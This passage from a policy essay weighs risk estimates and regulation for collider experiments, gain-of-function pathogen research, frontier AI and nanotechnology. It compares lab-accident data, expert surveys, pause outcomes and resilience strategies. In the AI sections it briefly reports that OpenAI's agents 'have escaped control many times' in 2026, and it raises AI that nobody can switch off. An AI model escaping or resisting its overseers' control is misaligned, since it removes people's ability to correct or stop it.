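The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they know that a mistake can kill. An argument can also fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important, or the calculations contain an error. If the theory, model and calculations are each 99 percent reliable, the whole argument is only about 97 percent reliable.

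Correcting a mistake in a risk estimate of 10 percent could move it up or down, but almost any correction to an estimate of one in a billion will be upward. A second safety argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is the best defence of CERN's habit of adding new safety studies to old ones, provided the studies don't share the same assumptions.

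The weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is made up in the example. That chance may be tiny, since a faulty proof that a dropped teacup can't destroy the Earth doesn't make teacups dangerous. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only two in a billion. So the formula is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it can't produce better ones. Johnson thinks the risk of a flawed assessment can't be quantified, so he would have judges examine the assessors instead.

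Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained instead that the collider teams had not asked how small a risk needed to be. He converted their upper bounds on the risk into expected deaths. CERN's main bound, one in 50 million over RHIC's ten-year run, corresponded to up to 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven's most cautious bound corresponded to up to 60,000, even after the team had lowered it. Kent stressed that these were only upper bounds and that the real risk was zero if current theory was right. He objected to offering the bounds as reassurance in themselves.

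Scientists had set such thresholds casually before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent found no calculation that would yield this figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had invented it. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help decide well in advance what risk was acceptable. Based on existing radiation policy, he argued for a ceiling of about 10^-15 a year, or one in a million billion, even if future generations are given no weight.

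It is hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment meets that standard. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, which nobody can measure either.

### Two estimates for bird flu research

The risk from pathogen research should be easier to estimate than the risk from colliders, because laboratories have had accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used American records to estimate the danger of making bird flu more contagious. High-containment laboratories had reported four infected workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Estimates from various models of the chance that one infection would spread worldwide ranged from 5 to 60 percent. They multiplied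 the two figures to get a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a flu pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. They estimated an expected loss of 2,000 to 1.4 million lives for each year of work in one laboratory. Their paper gives the death toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, but its own inputs produce about 17 million, a small example of the errors Ord and colleagues describe.

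Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made the Dutch virus, replied within weeks in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Using the same accident records, he calculated that a worker in his laboratory would be infected and pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. They answered in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015). The table lists the assumptions in dispute.

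| Fouchier's assumption | Effect on the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses should count, and the records contained none | Lower starting rate | Viral infections have occurred in laboratories elsewhere, and many go unreported |
| Sealed cabinets, trained staff and working in pairs make his laboratory safer | 10 times lower | No data support the figure, and people make mistakes |
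| Vaccines and antiviral drugs prevent most infections | About 14 times lower | The accident rate already reflects such protection for many microbes |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 times lower | Five to eight times is more realistic, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine keeps an exposed worker away from other people | 100 times lower | No data support the figure, and somebody must first notice the exposure |
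| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 times lower | The purpose of using ferrets was to learn about people |

Fouchier rightly pointed out that his laboratory was better protected than the average one in the records, and that he knew of no infections in a decade of such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a proper assessment should take extra precautions into account. But the three round numbers in the table, 10, 100 and 100, together lower the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000, and Fouchier acknowledged that he had assumed the first of them. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also doesn't rule out a rate almost as high as the one he wanted to replace. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three in 2,044, or 0.15 percent.

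The safeguards also depend on the virus staying in the laboratory. In all three accidents that the CDC had recently disclosed, staff had removed dangerous material from containment because they believed it was harmless. A sealed cabinet in Rotterdam would not protect someone who opened a mislabelled tube in another building.

Fouchier's last assumption also weakens his case for creating a virus he had once called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferret experiments are a poor guide to what happens in people, the risk is smaller, but so is the benefit, because health officials were using the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about. Fouchier had anticipated this objection, arguing that an animal model can be useful for basic science without predicting human disease. That is fair, but basic science is a weaker justification for a dangerous experiment than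 preventing a pandemic.

Ord's formula shows that even slight doubt about Fouchier's argument can raise the estimated risk far above his figure of one in 33 billion. Suppose a reader is 99 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of one in 10,000 if it were not. The combined risk is then about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt.

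The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later assessed the research for the US government. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American work at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have been too pessimistic, because the top of their range for a single laboratory equals the top of Gryphon's range for the whole country. But even if Gryphon's lowest figure were divided equally among a dozen laboratories, the risk from each would still be tens of thousands of times what Fouchier calculated.

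### What newer accident records add

Canada requires licensed laboratories to report every exposure to all but the mildest human pathogens. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) counted 71 confirmed incidents that affected 132 people. Only one incident led to a confirmed infection, with a common bacterium, and two others led to suspected infections. One confirmed infection among 1,052 licences is a rate of about 0.1 percent, close to the American figure from a decade earlier, though most of the licences were for less dangerous microbes. Human factors such as cutting corners or losing concentration contributed to 62 percent of the incidents, which supports Lipsitch and Inglesby's point about human error.

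In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases in 2023. One worker fell ill, and nobody else caught the disease. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* summarises older American records, which contain 639 reports and 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, with no deaths and no spread to other people. Few other countries keep comparable statistics. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 human infections worldwide in reports from 2000 to 2024, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how much laboratory work took place.

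These records are fairly good evidence that infections are uncommon. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow if the microbe were highly contagious, because most of the microbes in them don't pass easily from person to person, so researchers still need models to estimate that. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a laboratory worker infected with something like the original COVID-19 virus. Without routine testing, the worker started an outbreak of at least 50 cases 42 percent of the time. Weekly testing reduced this to between 20 and 30 percent. An outbreak of 50 cases is not yet a pandemic, but 42 percent is well within the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby used and thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for a single onward infection.

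### AI and nanotechnology

The available estimates for AI are opinions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and more than a third of respondents gave 10 percent or more. A separate group, asked only about such disasters resulting from a loss of control over AI, gave a median of 10 percent. Both medians can't be right, because the second question covers only some of the disasters in the first.

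The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Amodei's figure of about 25 percent is more than sixty times the superforecasters' median, although it includes outcomes short of extinction. Both surveys predate the models and the escapes of 2026.

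AI has never caused a catastrophe, so there is no past rate to show which of these figures is closest. OpenAI's agents have escaped control many times, but a catastrophe would require several further steps that have never happened. Past incidents are also a weaker guide for AI than for laboratory viruses, which change little from year to year. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the old one could not. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

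*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that regulators should use such estimates anyway. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and a decision-maker who can't avoid choosing has to work with rough expert judgement. The comparison is helpful, but it makes AI forecasters seem better informed than they are, because the *Challenger* engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights.

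One advantage of the AI estimates over those for colliders is that they aren't tiny. In a world of eight billion people, even a 0.38 percent risk means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A regulator who accepted any figure in the range would have reason to act, so the disagreement matters more to how expensive precautions should be than to whether to take them. Someone who puts the risk at practically zero can still object, but has to explain why their argument is so unlikely to be mistaken.

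There is even less data on molecular manufacturing. Nobody has built an assembler, so there are no escapes or near misses to count. Toxicologists can study how inhaled carbon nanotubes affect rats, but that doesn't help predict whether a machine could copy itself outdoors. An estimate would have to multiply the chance that such machines are possible, the chance that somebody builds one, and the chance that it escapes. The first depends on a question that Drexler and Smalley debated without resolving.

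### Deciding without a reliable number

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, on which Wilson's treaty would rest. The weak form in the climate convention does not specify what to do, while the strong form forbids a risky activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Posner called the original principle "too squishy" and offered a modest version, arguing that more wealth adds little to the happiness of people in rich countries and so is seldom worth a greater risk of catastrophe. Parson thought this version was barely less squishy. Posner's argument is also stronger for restricting a new gadget than for restricting a vaccine.

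Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on bird flu experiments protects people from an escaped virus but may leave them without a defence against a natural one. If both dangers are uncertain and serious, the principle prohibits both the research and a ban on it. People who think it gives a clear answer are usually considering only one of the two risks.

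A second objection concerns merely imagined threats. If tiny probabilities matter when the stakes are high enough, anybody can block anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends considering who is raising the concern, and adds that the problem hardly arises for AI, where the claimed probabilities are large. The German judges in the collider case used a similar test when they asked for a conceivable mechanism.

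In the mid-2000s Sunstein proposed narrower forms of precaution for harms that are irreversible or catastrophic. When a harm is irreversible and knowledge is improving, he argued, society should pay something extra to keep its options open, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. When a harm would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators should consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would use maximin only where the danger is plausible and avoiding it would not cost too much.

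Maximin works very well for mirror organisms, since little is lost by waiting and going ahead might destroy much of life on Earth. For AI and pandemic research, each side can describe a catastrophe that the other's policy might allow, such as an authoritarian state building the most powerful AI first, so applying maximin still requires deciding which catastrophe is worse. Maximin also ignores probability, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster counts as much as a one-in-ten disaster unless somebody first rules it out as implausible. Irreversibility is no clearer as a test, since the death of a patient during a delay is also irreversible.

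The third proposal puts the burden of proof on the researcher. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, attributes a version of it to Lipsitch and his co-authors, who would treat creating potential pandemic pathogens as unjustified unless an objective quantitative analysis shows otherwise. This makes the people best able to produce evidence responsible for doing so, and it stops a laboratory from benefiting from its failure to investigate.

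The standard objection is that nobody can prove the absence of a risk. Ord and colleagues show that some chance of error always remains, so demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban unless the regulator says how much risk is acceptable. The researcher also chooses the assumptions behind an estimate, and a reviewer who receives a figure like Fouchier's will need the expertise to examine them.

Lipsitch and Inglesby suggest a lighter burden, under which the researcher would have to show that the dangerous experiment offers more than safer flu research would for the same money. A board can often make that comparison without knowing whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, because the safer work carries almost no risk. The comparison is less useful when only the dangerous experiment can answer the question. Defenders of the bird flu work said its most valuable result was proof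 that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, and nobody could have proved that without making the virus.

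## Whether restrictions reduce the danger or move it elsewhere

Suppose a review board refuses to fund an experiment because it is too dangerous. The scientist may give it up, as the board intended, but she may also give up useful work that falls under the same rule. Or she may take the experiment to a private funder or a foreign laboratory, or describe it in a way that avoids review. The restriction makes the public safer only if it removes more danger than it adds elsewhere, and it is worthwhile only if that gain in safety outweighs the loss of useful research.

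### How much dangerous work the pathogen rules stopped

HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explains that NIH began the October 2014 pause on risky influenza, SARS and MERS research by writing to the leaders of 18 projects. Researchers on government contracts had to stop, but officials only asked those already spending a grant to pause voluntarily. The government expected to write a new policy in 12 months but took more than three years. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that by then the list had grown to 21 projects and NIH had exempted 10 of them.

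That left 11 projects frozen. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that only two of them went through the new review once the pause ended, and that both won approval after changes to reduce their risks. It is unclear what happened to the other nine. Their scientists may have dropped the experiments, redesigned them, found other funding or persuaded NIH that no review was necessary. These outcomes differ so much in their effect on safety that the number of paused projects is a poor measure of the danger averted.

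The department's reviewers had received only two more proposals by 2024. They allowed funding for the safer parts of one and rejected the other, so the 2017 framework completely blocked one project in seven years. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Some of them may have misunderstood the term, and several may have worked at the same place. But if most of them were right, there were few proposals because nearly all of this research was escaping review, not because hardly anyone wanted to do it.

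### Arguments over what counts

Research can escape review without anyone lying, because people can easily disagree about whether a rule applies when it depends on predicting an experiment's result. In May 2016, NIAID (2016), NIH's infectious disease institute, told EcoHealth Alliance that its coronavirus grant "may include Gain of Function (GoF) research" covered by the pause. The work, part of it in Wuhan, included building hybrid bat viruses and testing whether they could infect mice with human receptors. NIH eventually decided that the pause did not apply, but required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus.

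Epstein thinks the rules were subjective enough that NIH could legitimately make that decision. He traces a shouting match at a 2021 Senate hearing to the same vagueness. Rand Paul used "gain-of-function" for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, used it only for work that required special review. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19.

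In 2025, by contrast, officials broadened the category of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIAID staff listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged safe. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had acted "inappropriately" in shortening it. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, cites the *Washington Post*'s finding that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe.

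### Useful research lost

The 2014 pause soon affected some research that almost everybody wanted. Researchers had no mouse or other rodent in which to test drugs against MERS, and the NIH virologist Kanta Subbarao told KBIA (2014) that the moratorium had affected efforts to develop one. Adapting a virus to make mice ill can count as making it more harmful to mammals, even if the purpose is to find a treatment. Officials noticed the problem fairly quickly, and by late November they were citing animal models for MERS and SARS as examples of exceptions, according to minutes from the government's biosecurity advisers (NSABB, 2014).

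The 2025 suspensions lasted much longer. Treatment Action Group says *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* revealed them that July. It reports more than 40 suspended awards, including at least 22 on tuberculosis, close to the figures that 虎嗅网 translated from *Science* a year later. Officials had suspended twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the category for research that makes a microbe resist treatment. The group says most of the suspended studies were trying to find the genes that already let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system. In a letter, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

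Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a short delay to a good drug would mean more deaths. But nobody can tell which of these projects, if any, would have led to one. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions hampered the development of treatments and diagnostics and left the country more vulnerable. Hospital specialists made a similar complaint about the 2026 policy in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026). Their prediction is reasonable, but neither group cites a measured effect on any outbreak.

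Critics of the research reply that a ban would sacrifice few benefits, because the research has produced very little. When the pause ended in 2017, Lipsitch said that experiments to enhance viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed publications and interviewed eight specialists for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One supporter said it had helped scientists grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells so that they could test a vaccine. One critic said that developers make vaccines against threats found in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never occur outside it.

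Some of the critics GAO cites count research as beneficial only if it leads directly to an approved product, a harsh test that most basic research would fail. However, defenders of the bird flu experiments had promised better preparation for a pandemic, so it is fair to ask for evidence of that. The harm is equally hard to demonstrate. Seven of the eight specialists knew of no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, while the eighth thought COVID-19 had.

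The two sides are also partly talking about different experiments. Lipsitch criticised work that might create a pandemic virus, whereas the suspended projects include studies of a slow-spreading bacterium and of antibodies. A narrow ban could therefore prevent little useful research, even if a broad one would prevent a great deal.

Rules can also make research more expensive without forbidding it. *Pathogen Security* describes an attempt by Dias and colleagues to measure this after Congress tightened controls on dangerous microbes in 2002:

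| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 |

If the regulated microbes had followed *Klebsiella*, anthrax would have fallen only to about 11 papers and Ebola to about nine. The rules may explain the rest of the decline, but they took effect just as the anthrax attacks brought a lot of new money into the field, some of which may have paid for slower or more expensive research. The total number of papers on the two regulated microbes still rose.

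### Work that moves abroad or to private money

During the 2014 pause, some scientists wondered whether foreign laboratories would do the experiments instead, according to KAXE's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). Fouchier's case suggests that they could not easily do so. His laboratory was already abroad, but he said in 2017 that his NIH-funded work had been on hold for several years. A country that funds a large share of the world's research can restrain some foreign scientists by withholding money, but its influence will shrink if other governments replace that money.

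There is even less evidence on whether restrictions move research to private funders. Boston University's hybrid COVID-19 virus showed that a laboratory could do such work without federal money, but it did not show that federal rules had pushed the laboratory to do so. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work, but by December 2025 the government had not acted on the recommendation. Without a count of private experiments before and after a restriction, nobody can say how many have moved to private funding.

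Stem cell research provides better evidence. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. American work lagged for a couple of years and then recovered. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) found in *Growing Stem Cells* that the recovery after 2003 came from elite American institutions and from researchers with foreign partners. State money from California was also available. The restriction therefore changed who did the research and where more than it changed the amount of research.

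In 2010 a court briefly stopped federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, before an appeals court let it resume. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that of 370 stem cell researchers questioned afterwards, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic work and 34 were moving away from it. Even a short injunction can therefore affect research after the injunction ends.

The comparison between stem cell research and pathogen research has limits. Opponents of stem cell research objected to destroying embryos, but many foreign governments and American donors did not. Fear of a pandemic is more widely shared, so a scientist refused permission to enhance a virus may have trouble finding another sponsor. If she does find one, the consequences are worse than with stem cells, because the virus could escape from a foreign laboratory, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and still reach the country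 that banned the experiment.

### Would a halt give China the lead in AI?

Amodei fears that a unilateral American halt would let China take the lead. The outcome depends on how far behind China is and how fast it would advance without American progress to follow.

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese models on a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI, using a combination of harder tests, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch's measure is probably the better guide, since a casual user may not notice which of two good models is more capable. Both measures cover only models that outsiders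 could test, so the American lead may be larger once unreleased models are counted.

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and stops developing new models for a year. If Chinese companies keep their usual pace, they catch up after seven months and end the year five months ahead. To stay behind, they would have to make less than seven months' progress in twelve, which means working at less than about 58 percent of their usual pace. Lifland and his co-authors expect China to slow down, but Chinese companies could still copy existing American models during the halt. They might therefore slow down only after they had caught up and had nothing left to copy.

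No country has stopped frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence on whether a halt would reduce the danger or move it elsewhere. OpenAI's six-day pause was far too short to provide any. How much losing the lead matters depends on the danger. It matters a great deal if the worry is that a hostile government will use powerful AI as a weapon. If the worry is instead that nobody can control such a system, a Chinese one would be no better, but a halt that only changed which country built it would not have helped.

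The best argument that controls on frontier AI could work is that few organisations would have to obey them. The nonprofits' lawsuit in San Francisco names five companies, which include most of the leading American developers. Most of the best chips for frontier training come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a limit, they could apply it to nearly everyone capable of breaking it. A similar agreement on pathogens would have to cover laboratories in dozens of countries, and many of these laboratories are small enough to hide. Canada alone has more than a thousand licences for work with human pathogens.

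This advantage applies to the most advanced models of the day and is temporary for any particular capability. In the earlier example, a large training run cost about $139 million. If the computation needed for the same result falls threefold each year, a comparable model costs about $15 million after two years and less than $2 million after four. By then a government would have to watch hundreds of companies instead of five. Limiting the most advanced models may therefore give governments several years to prepare for a dangerous capability, but it can't keep that capability scarce indefinitely.

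### Developing protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and called this differential technological development. A government would slow dangerous technologies where it could and speed up those that protect against them. It might pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, better ventilation or early detection of outbreaks. In AI, it might pay for secure test environments and tools that find flaws in software before attackers do.

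A good vaccine has a major advantage over a ban because it protects people whether the virus came from a bat, a foreign laboratory or a terrorist. It still works if the dangerous research has moved abroad, and nobody has to agree on a definition of gain-of-function research first.

But protective research can be dangerous. One of GAO's examples is a vaccine against Ebola that would spread from one wild animal to another, so nobody would have to catch and inject them all. GAO classed the experiments as gain-of-function research of concern because they made an infectious agent more infectious. Software that finds flaws works as well for an attacker as for a defender. A new vaccine may also come too late, because it has to be tested, manufactured and accepted by the public while the virus is already spreading.

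American policy has not always followed this approach. Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cancelled dozens of studies of vaccines and treatments on the grounds that the COVID-19 pandemic was over. Nine of the cancelled awards funded centres developing antiviral drugs against pathogens that might cause new pandemics. Two months later the President suspended funding for dangerous research. Restricting hazardous experiments while cutting work on defences may leave the public no safer.

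### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping the models from people or on aligning every one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and "must become central", alongside alignment and other measures.

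Their case rests partly on a forecast that institutions will slow AI's effects. A model might design a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials still take years. They accept that AI may improve quickly and even automate AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They criticise both the executives who think superintelligence will sweep institutions aside and the opponents who rely mainly on slowing AI down. They grant that a slower pace "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

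Resilience makes good sense for harms from which a society can recover. A hospital with paper records and a tested backup can survive a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attacker used. Much work remains, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

The clinical trial example also exposes a weakness, because institutions often slow the defence more than the attack. A terrorist can release a pathogen without asking anyone, while the company that makes a treatment needs a regulator's approval to sell it. Kapoor and his co-authors could answer that this is why they want faster drug testing and reformed institutions. Those changes would help, but reforming institutions is also slow.

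*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that superintelligent AI could change far more than they allow. If that is right, experience with ordinary technologies may be a poor guide to how much time institutions will have. Resilience also requires enough people and working institutions to survive the initial disaster. Resilience could greatly reduce deaths in a severe pandemic, but offers little protection against a mirror microbe that no immune system recognises or an AI system that nobody can switch off.
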